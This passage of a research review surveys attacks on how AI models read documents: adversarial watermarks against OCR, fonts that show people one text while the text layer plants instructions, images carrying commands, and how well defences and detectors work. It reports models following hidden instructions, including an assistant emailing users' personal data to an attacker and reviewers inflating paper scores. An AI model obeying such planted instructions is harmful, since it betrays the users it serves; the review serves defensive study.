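A version of the watermark designed for several sizes worked better on shrunken pages, causing failure rates of 23% to 41% on Qwen, so resizing alone is not a dependable defence.

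Compression may have contributed to Sun and colleagues' poor results, because their system saved every image as a JPEG before DeepSeek-OCR received it.

Fooling a model with printed text is even harder. Song and Shmatikov got Tesseract to misread a printed and scanned "superiority" as "inferiority", but the change had to be about five times as large as in their digital examples, and the word was visibly noisy. Larger changes often made Tesseract reject the image as too poor to read. Glyph-shape codes, which come with their own decoders, survive scanning much better.

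Some simpler systems remain vulnerable on paper. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested programs that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The researchers altered images of 500 bubbles, printed them and scanned them back in. Two of the programs were very susceptible to changes the researchers judged imperceptible on paper, and two others made some errors. A program's weakness against digital images didn't reliably predict its weakness against printed ones. These programs choose between only two answers, though, so the results don't show that a printed page could make a model read a sentence chosen by an attacker.

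### Letters compared with the whole image

An attacker who changes only letters has fewer pixels to work with, but Han and colleagues found that this can be enough to garble a page. Their watermark letters covered only about 8% of the page and didn't need to touch the text underneath. When they moved the watermark off the text and into blank areas, Qwen failed on 99% of questions. InternVL failed on 22%, compared with 64% when the watermark was mostly over text.

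The shapes of the watermark letters hardly mattered. In a test on InternVL, plain rectangles covering the same area caused failures on 69.5% of questions, compared with 72.0% for letters. The area mattered much more, with failures rising from 23% for the smallest watermark to 78% for the largest. The letters were mainly a place to put the pattern where readers expect to see some grey.

Pintore and colleagues compared changes to the whole page with changes to a small square in one corner. Pix2Struct gave the attacker's chosen answer almost every time in both cases. But Donut's rate fell from just under 80% with whole-page changes to below 20% with the square, even though the researchers allowed much stronger changes to the pixels in the square.

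Surrounding text can also help a model recover. *AIRRI* (2026), a project to develop text that people can read but machines can't, added adversarial noise to selected lines of documents. GOT-OCR, a VLM, got up to about 20% of characters wrong when it received those lines on their own, but its error rate stayed near zero on the full page. Part of the difference may be because GOT-OCR is designed to read full pages rather than separate lines.

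FontCode changes only the outlines of the page's own letters, and none of these experiments was limited in that way. Song and Shmatikov could change any pixel in a line of text, including the blank space around the letters, while Han and colleagues kept the outlines fixed and changed the shading inside them. Slight changes to outlines would affect far fewer pixels than a watermark across the whole page, so they would probably give an attacker much less control over what the model reads.

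## Can a font show people one text and give the model another?

A font can show people one text and give software another if the software reads the document's text layer. The trick fails when a model receives only a screenshot or scan, because it gets the same shapes as a person. Researchers have used mismatched fonts to pass complete instructions to language models, storing the instructions in the character codes and using the letter shapes only to hide them.

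### One sentence with two meanings

A font can draw the character code for "M" as a different letter. Suppose a club sends its members a document that stores the sentence "The picnic is on Monday." The font used for the last word draws "S" for "M" and "u" for "o", so everyone who opens it reads "The picnic is on Sunday."

| Route | What the software receives | The day it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction, or copy and paste | The codes for "Monday" | Monday |
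| Screenshot | Pixels in the shape of "Sunday" | Sunday |
| Printing and scanning | The same shapes, slightly blurred | Sunday |

A model might misread a blurry scan, but it couldn't recover "Monday" from one, because the printer put only the letter shapes on the paper. If the scanner's software then runs OCR and saves a searchable PDF, the new text layer will contain "Sunday", matching the printed word.

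Some systems receive both the text layer and a picture of the page. The model then has two conflicting dates, and its answer depends on which one it uses.

Members could discover the mismatch by pasting the sentence into an email, where an ordinary font would show "Monday". The font hides the text only from people who read by sight, so a blind member using a screen reader, a program that reads the text layer aloud, would hear "Monday" from the start.

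### Mismatches that nobody intended

Text layers also contain accidental errors. *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, from the accessible publishing group DAISY Consortium, examines a 317-page report by a Canadian public inquiry. The report's pages show "COVID" and "SUV", but the text layer contains "COvID" and "SUv". Acrobat and MuPDF, which extracted the stored text, reproduced these errors, while the tools that read images of the pages got the words right.

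Some archiving rules allow such faults. Hendall (2026) explains in *Why PDF/A's conformance level "b" fails machine reading* that the basic level of PDF/A, a standard for long-term storage, guarantees how a document looks but doesn't require the table that translates glyphs back into characters. Without the table, extraction software has to guess the characters. Hendall considers plausible but wrong text the worst outcome, because the software reports no error.

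A mismatch is therefore not proof of an attack, and a program that flags every mismatch will flag some honest documents.

### From search engines to language models

Deliberate attacks of this kind predate today's AI assistants. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) targeted services that extracted text from PDFs and ignored the fonts. They rebuilt a conference's system for matching papers to reviewers and showed that an author could steer a paper to a chosen reviewer by changing its stored keywords. They also kept the plagiarism checker Turnitin from detecting copied text. Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo indexed their test papers by text that readers would not see, but the attack failed on Google. Markwood and colleagues say such services avoided OCR because it took too much computing.

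Those services only compared or counted words, whereas a language model may act on them. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used mismatched fonts to plant instructions in web pages and PDFs. In one test, they instructed models to pass on a particular company slogan or political view. With PDFs, this worked 70% of the time for slogans and 63% for political views. With web pages, the rates were 47% and 20%, perhaps because the surrounding HTML code interfered.

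In another test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had access to a user's Gmail account and permission to send messages without asking. The planted instruction was to email personal details from the chat to an attacker. With direct instructions, Claude sent names in 50% of 60 trials and phone numbers in 43%, but never Social Security or credit card numbers. With more roundabout instructions, it sent Social Security numbers in 20% of trials and credit card numbers in 30%.

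### The reviewer study

Peer review is a natural target because authors control the submitted file and may suspect that a reviewer will give it to a language model. Some authors have hidden requests for praise in their papers, typically in white text on a white background. ICLR, a major AI conference, treats hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct in its 2026 rules.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested how well requests for positive reviews work when a font conceals them. Each of 12 models reviewed 898 papers submitted to two large AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, both in their original form and with a request added at the beginning. The request was in the stored text, but a person would see something like a copyright notice there.

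The main results cover papers that a model originally scored below 8 out of 10. The table shows, for eight of the models, how often the score rose after the researchers added the instruction.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.4% | 52.6% | 35.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.2% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
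| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0% | 59.2% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.2% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |

Newer GPT models were much more resistant than older ones, but the Gemini models were vulnerable at all three conferences. Llama-3.3-70B raised every score at two of them, but that result means little because it had scored only about 20 papers below 8 at one conference and 10 at the other.

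Rates near 10% may not reflect the attack at all, because a model can score the same paper differently each time and the study didn't compare two reviews of an unaltered paper. The same problem affects the finding that the instruction softened criticism. Even the resistant models listed fewer weaknesses for roughly a third of papers, but they had been told to list between three and five, so the number could easily vary by chance.

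Li and colleagues also describe a score of 8 as the acceptance level, although the scale they gave the models for ICLR put the threshold at 6. Some of the papers they call low-scoring would therefore have been accepted anyway. The increases for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini are still too big to dismiss.

### Position and wording

Li and colleagues tested position and wording on only one model, Gemini-3-Flash, and fewer than 100 ICLR papers. An instruction raised 91% of scores when placed at the end of the paper, 73% at the beginning and 58% in the middle. Xiong and colleagues had found the opposite with other models and tasks. Their slogan instructions worked 40% of the time near the top of a document and 20% near the bottom. The best position evidently depends on the model or the task, so neither result is a reliable guide to other systems.

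Wording mattered more. Across five versions of the instruction, the share of scores that rose ranged from 37% to 100%. The version that always worked asked for a specific score, which gave it an advantage in a test that measured scores. Repeating an instruction up to nine times didn't help.

Li and colleagues don't say whether the models received images of the pages as well as the text. If the models did receive images, the vulnerable ones followed the stored instruction even though the images showed a harmless notice. Otherwise, the study tested only how models respond to text.

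### When a system could check the picture

*Noroboto*, a post by the legal software maker Tritium, reports a test of AI platforms that could have looked at the page. The test contract showed "Maryland" as the state whose law applied, but its stored text contained "Delaware". Every platform answered "Delaware" when given a Word file, and most did when given a PDF. The post doesn't name the platforms or give their number.

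The strongest models did better on a contract whose entire stored text was scrambled. They detected that the text was unreadable, converted the pages to pictures and used OCR to recover the visible words. Tritium suspects that AI agents rely on stored text if it looks reasonable, because rendering and reading every page takes more work. A single false word in an otherwise normal contract would not trigger that extra work.

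### Assistants that call a dangerous page safe

The security firm LayerX reversed the trick with a web page that showed people instructions for giving an attacker control of their computer, while the stored text was mostly harmless fan fiction about a video game. In December 2025, LayerX asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether the page was safe, and none detected the danger.

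LayerX reported the problem to seven companies and published their replies:

| Company | Reply |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted the report and opened a case |
| Google | Accepted it as high priority, then closed it in January 2026 because the attack relied too much on social engineering |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Dia | Outside the scope of their reporting programmes |
| Perplexity | A known limitation of language models, not a security vulnerability |

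According to LayerX, only Microsoft fully addressed the issue.

The companies have a point that this differs from most prompt injection. The assistants didn't obey a hidden command or leak data, and the user still had to carry out the instructions by hand. But a wary user might ask an assistant about a page to avoid being tricked, and these assistants vouched for the page without seeing the text the user saw.

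All eleven assistants read the page's HTML without rendering it. An assistant working from a screenshot would have seen the dangerous instructions, so LayerX goes too far in saying that the method can compromise every AI system on the market.

Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) advises people to paste the exact command into an assistant instead of asking about the page. Pasting it would expose this trick, because the visible instructions were stored as gibberish.

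### Reading the page back with OCR

The obvious defence is to render the document, read the picture with OCR and compare the result with the text layer. In the picnic example, the program would find "Sunday" in one and "Monday" in the other.

Markwood and colleagues thought that checking every character this way would be slow and cause too many false alarms. A long document may have 50,000 to 75,000 characters, but its fonts typically use only 100 to 2,000 different characters. They proposed drawing each different character once, reading it with OCR and comparing the result with its character code. Tritium built a similar check for the letters and digits in embedded fonts, though it says detection isn't guaranteed. Ordinary security software is no substitute, as Xiong and colleagues found when they tested their fonts with 60 antivirus programs and none raised an alarm.

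Reading rendered text with OCR can also defeat tricks that need no special font. Some Unicode characters are invisible, and some letters from different alphabets look the same but have different codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", so software that reads the codes treats them as different letters. A team including Anderson and Conti used imperceptible encoding changes to manipulate results from Google, Bing and their chatbots. An invisible character produces no pixels for OCR to read, and OCR will usually read a look-alike as the letter a person would expect.

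A system can go further and give the model only the rendered picture or its OCR transcript. This removes the mismatch, and using the picture may also weaken planted commands. But the system then loses the headings, tables and other structure stored in the file, and becomes subject to errors in reading the image.

### Where OCR and people disagree

OCR protects against look-alikes only if it reads altered letters as people do. Markwood and colleagues found that OCR mistook the Icelandic letter "þ" for "p", which would have made their program raise a false alarm. They therefore gave the program a list of similar characters to treat as equivalent, but this also prevents it from warning when one of those characters is swapped for its look-alike.

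People often disagree about which altered text is readable. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) replaced letters in common English words with characters from over 100 scripts. They showed raters two altered versions of a word and asked which was more legible, or whether both or neither were legible. All three raters agreed on only 49% of the pairs in the test set. Neither the number of letters replaced nor the distance between the new characters and the originals predicted legibility well.

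Boucher and colleagues had used accents to confuse TrOCR, an OCR model. After training on these ratings, it picked the more legible version 86% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. But Seth and colleagues also gave the model the original word, which a program checking an untrusted document wouldn't have. The raters saw words without any context, so people reading whole sentences could probably cope with more heavily altered letters than these results suggest.

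Image readers also make mistakes on ordinary pages. In the DAISY Consortium's tests, Mistral OCR turned the place name "Portapique" into "Portuguese" in all five runs, and several tools corrected the report's typing errors without being asked. Comparing their output with the text layer would flag these changes as mismatches even though the text layer was right.

The OCR program has to be trustworthy too. Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Threats*, trained OCR models to add invisible characters to their output whenever a small mark appeared in the image. They report success of around 90%, but their score averages how often the model added the character with how accurately it read everything else, so an untampered model scored about 50%. The attack also requires control over the training data or the OCR model, which someone who only sends a document wouldn't have.

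Even a perfect OCR check would miss a glyph-shape code, because the visible letters match their stored codes and the comparison finds nothing wrong.

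## Do models obey instructions that reach them as pixels?

Models do obey instructions in images, but usually less often than the same instructions sent as text. A model can transcribe a command correctly and still not follow it. So even if an attacker gets hidden words past people and into a model, the model may not act on them.

### When text and image disagree

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six VLMs pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to reply in French and to reply in German. One instruction in each pair was ordinary text, and the other was text in an image. Both were harmless, and nothing in the prompt marked either as less trustworthy.

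Models nearly always followed an instruction when it was the only one they received, whether it was typed or shown in an image. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, all six models followed the typed one more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about twice as likely to follow the typed instruction, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as likely. Each model faced 420 of these conflicts, so Kimi must have followed the image only about once, which makes the figure of 300 very imprecise.

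### Redrawing text as a defence

Zhang and colleagues used this preference to build a defence called Pictionary. Before a document or a tool's output reaches the model, software redraws it as an image of black letters on white. The user's request and the developer's rules stay as text. The model can still read the document, but it is less likely to obey any command in it because the command arrives as an image.

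The tests covered ten models on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, the user asks for a summary of a document and answers to three questions about it, but the model also receives a planted command to use an unrelated tool, for example to transfer money. AgentDojo tests agents that use tools for banking, office work, travel and Slack messages, with the command planted in a tool's output.

Redrawing the text never raised the attack success rate across seven fixed attacks. GPT-5.4 mini's rate on DirectInject fell from 75% to zero, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on AgentDojo fell from 83.1% to 41.5%. Some models were still easy to attack, such as Grok 4.3, whose rate on DirectInject was 64.3%.

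Fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, so the researchers also used adaptive attacks. Two automated systems refined planted text by trial and error, and seven human experts spent 144 hours attacking four of the models. The researchers then used AgentDojo's banking tasks to try every attack that anyone had found. The table shows how often at least one attack worked.

| Model | Content as text | Content as an image |
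|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

On DirectInject, which the human experts didn't attack, the worst-case rate fell from 100% to 17.8% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 98.2% to 10.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The defence helped three models a lot but barely helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The small improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 may mean nothing. The paper says that every model was tested on the same 45 cases, but the percentages for these two are consistent only with a total of 42. If the total was 42, each improvement amounts to one case.

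### Attacks that start as images

Pictionary doesn't protect against untrusted content that is already an image, such as a screenshot or a scan. Zhang and colleagues treat image-based attacks as out of scope and write that "our defense offers no protection against them". Their attackers could choose only the words, because the defender's software turned those words into an image. But someone who plants text on a web page for a screenshot agent also controls how the text looks.

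A screenshot agent may still benefit from the model's preference for typed instructions. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that existing ways of writing commands on images worked at most 18% of the time on commercial models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while their own adaptive attack worked at least 47%. They too suspect that models treat words in an image as data, perhaps because they get less practice following instructions there. But their results show that a persistent attacker can succeed more often than the low success rate for simple commands suggests.

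### What the defence costs

Redrawing simple documents as images barely reduced accuracy. With no attack present, all ten models completed every DirectInject task from images. On AgentDojo, most models' scores changed little, though Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's fell by 9 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose by 7.

Performance fell more on programming tasks, because an agent that edits a file often has to quote exactly the text it wants to replace. On 100 software-repair tasks, switching from text to images lowered GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because the quoted passage wasn't in the file rose from 0.8% with text to 37.4% with images, although the agent could try again. In these tests and a set of customer-service tasks, images also raised the cost of running the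 models by 26% to 55%.

Models can also be worse at combining facts from different parts of a document when they receive it as page images instead of text. Liu and colleagues asked six models questions that required two separate pieces of evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.2 with text and 36.7 with page images. GPT-5-nano's score fell by about a tenth with images, and the other four models' scores fell little or not at all.

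Reading errors could make the defence look better than it is. If a model misreads the attacker's account number and sends the money to the wrong place, AgentDojo counts the attack as a failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted harmful actions with wrong details as successes. This raised the success rate for the fixed attacks on images by at most 6.2 points, so such errors explain little of the protection.

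### What the command asks for

Whether a model obeys also depends on what it is told to do. Liu and colleagues planted three kinds of command in 191 documents: to add a line after the answer, to put the answer in a particular format, and to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table shows success rates for the first and third.

| Model | Add a line: text | Add a line: image | Replace the answer: text | Replace the answer: image |
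|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% | 5.01% | 98.73% | 77.96% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% | 0.00% | 29.53% | 1.12% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% | 0.00% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% | 47.27% | 30.57% | 0.24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% | 4.48% | 0.24% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% | 0.61% | 3.60% | 0.00% |

With page images, Qwen's rate of adding the line fell from 73.78% to 5.01%, but it still replaced its answer 77.96% of the time. Testing it only with added lines would therefore overstate how much page images protect it. Gemini, by contrast, added the line in nearly half the trials with images but almost never replaced its answer. Results for the formatting command were similar to those for the added line, and Gemini again obeyed most often, at 59.79% with images.

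Qwen rarely added the line when given images, even when it could read the pages. On the 46 documents for which it answered perfectly from both text and images, it added the line 72.39% of the time with text and 3.37% with images.

The protection was also fragile. In a smaller test that put the command on its own page, Qwen added the line from images more than half the time. When the attacker could try up to eight versions of that command, the gap between text and images shrank from about 37 points to 3 for Qwen, but GPT-5-nano remained much harder to attack through images even after eight tries.

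### Reading without following

To separate failures to read a command from failures to obey it, Liu and colleagues asked three models to copy out the planted passage from page images. On the same pages, they also measured how often each model obeyed the command while answering an ordinary question. These are the results for the command to add a line:

| Model | Copied out the command | Carried it out |
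|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.11% | 37.78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.86% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5-nano | 51.75% | 0.00% |

All three models could often read the commands they didn't follow. When the user's message permitted instructions from the document, Gemini carried out every command to add a line or change the format, whether the document was an image or text. The pages were the same as in the tests without that permission, so Gemini must have been able to read the commands it ignored there.

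A model that fails to copy a command may still have read it. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen to copy the replacement command from a text document, it followed the command instead of copying it in 89 of 90 trials.

Models can also obey instructions printed in images. For the benchmark *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) printed tasks clearly on images and asked models only to transcribe them. One image contained a request to classify a restaurant review, and Qwen3-VL-8B answered "Negative" instead of copying the text. Including these images lowered MiMo-VL-7B's average score on the benchmark by nearly 7 points but hardly changed Qwen3.5-35B's. The averages also cover ordinary tasks, so they don't show how often each model carried out the printed task instead of transcribing it.

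### The same page as a transcript

Converting a page image back into text with OCR removes much of the protection that images give against embedded instructions. On 89 documents, Qwen obeyed commands to add a line or change the format 70.96% of the time from the original text, 41.80% from OCR transcripts, despite their errors, and 1.11% from the page images. A product that extracts text from screenshots, as Comet may have done, would therefore lose much of this protection.

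A similar gap appears in tasks that involve no attack. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave models school maths problems as text and as images. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.56% of them as text and 30.71% as images. When it transcribed each image and then received its own transcription as text, it solved 94.77%. Most models wrote much shorter answers to the image versions and skipped the working. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) likewise found that models did worse on maths problems in images, although they could read the images well.

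However, Sun and colleagues found that the gap often shrank or reversed with real documents. On questions about scientific papers, all five models they tested did better with images of the original PDF pages than with text. The researchers think this is because real PDFs resemble documents in the models' training data. The studies of obedience used specially drawn pages, so models might respond differently to commands on real scans and screenshots.

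### How an image carries a command

Liu and colleagues also examined how Qwen processes a command internally. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier parts of its input, and the researchers blocked attention to the tokens where the command appeared. When the command was text, its success rate for adding a line fell from 90.63% to zero. When it was in an image, the rate fell from 53.13% to 46.88%, and only blocking attention to the whole page stopped the command from working.

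The likely reason is that the vision encoder shares information between different parts of a page before passing it to the language model, so tokens for blank paper or unrelated sentences may also contain information about the command. Removing only the tokens that cover the command would therefore be too late, and a defence would have to erase the words from the image before the encoder processes it.

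### Type size and image quality

Models are usually less likely to obey smaller or blurrier text, though this effect has limits. In Liu and colleagues' tests, larger type and wider images both made Qwen more likely to obey, but enlarging the type made less difference when the image already had a high resolution.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026), an ICLR workshop study, tested the effect of type size on four models. The study presented each of 1,000 harmful requests as text and as images in 12 type sizes. The table shows how often the models complied.

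| Model | Smallest type | Most effective size | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 7.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 21.6% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9% | 48.2% | 48.9% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 15.0% | 75.5% | 85.0% |

Compliance rose steeply over the first few type sizes and then levelled off, perhaps because larger type helps only until the model can read the words. After that, how readily a model complies with requests may matter more than type size. GPT-4o complied with far fewer requests than Mistral even when the type was large.

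Heavy blur reduced Claude's compliance from 18.0% to 0.7% and Mistral's from 74.5% to 26.7%. Halving the contrast made little difference to any model, but people can still easily see text at half contrast, so this is weak evidence about faint text. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Claude as relatively stable when the image was rotated, but its compliance fell by about half in their table, much like Mistral's. Small differences in these results are unreliable, since Qwen's rate for the same font size was 48.2% in one experiment and 43.4% in another.

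The user's message in the study told the model to follow the image, unlike in indirect prompt injection. The requests were also harmful in themselves, so a model could refuse because it recognized the harm, whereas a planted command to email a document may look harmless.

In a follow-up, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) examined why small text fails, using 50 images with tiny text that GPT-4o hadn't complied with. GPT-4o couldn't read the text in 35 cases and refused in 10. Altering the images to make the text more legible to the model mostly turned reading failures into refusals. Reading failures fell to 10, refusals rose to 28, and GPT-4o complied only once.

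### Why typed instructions carry more weight

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to training. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it to follow instructions. The instructions in this second stage are mostly typed, while images usually appear as material to describe or answer questions about. A model may therefore learn to follow typed instructions but to read text in images without acting on it.

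Li, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Text as Images*, moved typed questions into the picture. On one set of questions about photographs, the score of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, fell from 61.27 to 0.38. A similar model trained on 846,000 examples with instructions printed in the images scored 54.76. LLaVA's difficulty was partly with reading, because it often couldn't copy out the printed instructions accurately.

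Zhang and colleagues compared four newer models before and after training to follow instructions. This training raised Qwen3.5-9B's attack success rate from 2.4% to 69.0% for text but only from zero to 4.8% for images. But the base version of InternVL3.5-38B already obeyed 50.0% of planted commands in text and 2.4% in images, so instruction training can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers then trained three open models on 12,379 harmless instructions presented as images. The success rate of image attacks on these models rose by 13 to 19 points, even though the training contained no attacks. This is good evidence that ordinary training can erode the protection. But the researchers didn't train comparison models on the same instructions as text, so some of the increase may come from the models becoming more likely to follow instructions in any form.

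The gap also appears with speech. When the team converted planted text into audio, GPT-Audio Mini's attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3%, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's from about 50% to 15.8%. Models may obey instructions in images and speech more often as developers train them to take instructions in those forms. Training agents to operate computers from screenshots could have this effect even if developers don't intend it.

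Training with images can also make models more resistant. In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) trained two Qwen models to put the developer's rules first when a user's request conflicted with them. For the smaller model, training on conflicts in typed text lowered compliance with harmful requests printed in images from 13.81% to 9.84%, and training on a mixture of typed conflicts and conflicts printed in images lowered it to zero. How a model is trained to treat the words in an image therefore matters more than whether its training includes such words.

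A model that resists plainly printed requests may still comply with disguised ones. When the smaller model had to decode mirrored text, training on typed conflicts raised its compliance from 21.62% to 29.15%, though mixed training lowered it to 8.08%.

### From visible to hidden commands

People could see all the commands in these studies. Hidden text with the same wording would probably succeed less often, because small or faint words tend to be harder for a model to read, and there is no obvious reason a model would be more likely to obey them. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, models followed fainter commands less often.

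A model can't obey hidden text unless it can read it, but it may not obey everything it reads. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied out 91% of visible commands to add a line but obeyed only 38% of them, so a hidden command that it read equally well could still fail most of the time.

An instruction hidden in letter shapes would face the same obstacle, but only after the model had decoded it, which is the harder problem. Even a model with the codebook might report the recovered sentence to the user rather than obey it. But if the model wrote the sentence out and a later step received it as text, the command could gain the extra weight that models give to typed words.

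## Do current detectors notice instructions that people cannot see?

Detectors are fairly good at finding hidden instructions that a file or web page stores as text, especially if the wording looks like a command. They mostly miss attacks made of tiny changes to pixels. The developers of the detectors covered below didn't test any of them on a message that exists only in letter shapes, so what a detector inspects is the best guide to how it would handle one.

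### What each kind of detector inspects

- Text detectors receive words that software has extracted from a page or transcribed with OCR, and judge whether they look like an attack.
- Document checkers compare a file's text layer with the rendered page, or search the file's internal structure for signs of hidden text.
- Image detectors receive a screenshot or picture. Some ask a VLM whether it contains an attack, and others calculate statistics from the pixels.
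- Page guards receive a screenshot together with the page's code and the user's task.
- Action guards receive the action an agent is about to take and check whether it fits the user's task.

Text detectors and OCR comparisons cannot find a message encoded in glyph shapes, because the altered letters still spell the visible words. An image detector receives the altered letters, but it would have to treat very slight differences between them as suspicious. An action guard could raise an alarm without finding the message if the agent tried to do something its user hadn't asked for.

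Researchers describe a detector's performance by its true positive rate, the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless samples it flags by mistake. Both rates matter because even a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate.

### Twelve detectors on the same attacks

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 12 detectors on six published attacks against web agents. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who compared commands in text with commands in page images.) Four of the attacks add readable words to a page, for example in pop-ups, posts or messages. The other two make small computed changes to pixels. VWA-Adv alters a product photo so that a captioning model describes it in the attacker's words. WebInject alters the pixels of a whole page so that the agent takes a particular action, and requires full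 access to the agent's model.

The benchmark contains 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless passages of text, and 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. The researchers read every malicious passage and found that 601 contained an explicit instruction. The other 390 were meant to mislead the agent without an explicit instruction, for instance by stating a false price.

One of the five text detectors, PromptArmor, uses GPT-4o to judge whether a passage contains a malicious instruction. Known-answer detection prompts a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the passage that follows. If the secret word is missing from the output, the model probably followed an instruction in the passage instead. DataSentinel uses the same method with a model trained against a simulated attacker. Meta's PromptGuard is a small classifier trained on known attacks. Embedding-T classifies a passage by its embedding,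 a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning.

PromptArmor did best, flagging about 28% of the malicious passages and 0.1% of the harmless ones. DataSentinel flagged 18% of the malicious passages and PromptGuard 9%. Known-answer detection and Embedding-T flagged none.

Detection depended heavily on wording. At least one of the five detectors flagged 288 of the 601 passages with an explicit instruction, but only 17 of the 390 without one. Even an explicit instruction could escape detection if other text surrounded it, as in the pop-up attack, where the detectors flagged 3 of 216 passages. When Liu and colleagues rewrote a set of planted posts to keep the attacker's aim but remove the explicit instruction, PromptArmor's true positive rate fell from 70% to 36%. A text detector may therefore miss an attack even after the hidden words have been extracted from the page.

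Two of the five image detectors ask a VLM, either GPT-4o or the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B, whether an image contains an attack. A third uses a version of LLaVA trained for the task, and a fourth classifies image embeddings. The fifth, JailGuard, makes slightly altered copies of an image and checks whether a model describes them inconsistently. The table shows how often GPT-4o, the best of the five, raised an alarm, and how often at least one of the five did.

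| Images | GPT-4o | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| WASP: planted posts | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| VPI: planted pop-ups, emails and messages | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| EIA: extra page elements | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| Pop-up attack | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| VWA-Adv: altered product photos | 3.0% | 28.9% |
| VWA-Adv: screenshots containing those photos | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| WebInject: altered page pixels | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Harmless pictures | 0.0% | 4.4% |
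| Harmless screenshots | 0.3% | 16.8% |

The true positive rates of 12% and 12.8% for screenshots with altered pixels overstate how many attacks the detectors noticed. Together, the detectors flagged 16.8% of harmless screenshots, so they were slightly less likely to flag an attacked page than a clean one. Their detection rate was clearly higher than their false positive rate only for the altered product photos shown on their own.

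EIA is the attack in this benchmark closest to faint text, because it adds page elements with low opacity. But Liu and colleagues group it with attacks that visibly change a page, and they don't report how faint the words were. GPT-4o's 77.6% is therefore weak evidence about text that people would overlook.

Adjusting the detectors' sensitivity wouldn't have helped much. For four of them, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen malicious sample would get a higher score than a harmless one. The results ranged from 52% to 61%, and guessing would give 50%.

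Training on one attack also did little to prepare a detector for others. After training on planted posts from WASP, Embedding-T flagged 90% of other WASP posts but none of the passages from the other attacks. The image classifier sometimes did better on unfamiliar attacks, but it then flagged up to 20% of harmless screenshots. A detector trained on today's attacks may therefore miss text hidden in a new way, even if the right training would make that text easy to detect.

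False alarms also add up across a page. The combined text detectors flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. A typical page in that part of the benchmark contained six or seven such items, so the researchers estimate that about 15.5% of harmless pages would trigger at least one alarm.

### A quick check of the screenshot

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for agents that work from screenshots alone. Its first check measures how much edge strength varies across the image, on the theory that injected content makes a page unusually uniform. Its second runs OCR on the screenshot and on a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which can bring out pale text, and searches the extracted text for phrases that request clicks or passwords, offer links or try to override the user's task.

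On average, SnapGuard caught 66% of the attacks in WAInjectBench and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless images, though it wrongly flagged 14% of harmless screenshots. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image, almost all of it for OCR, while GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds.

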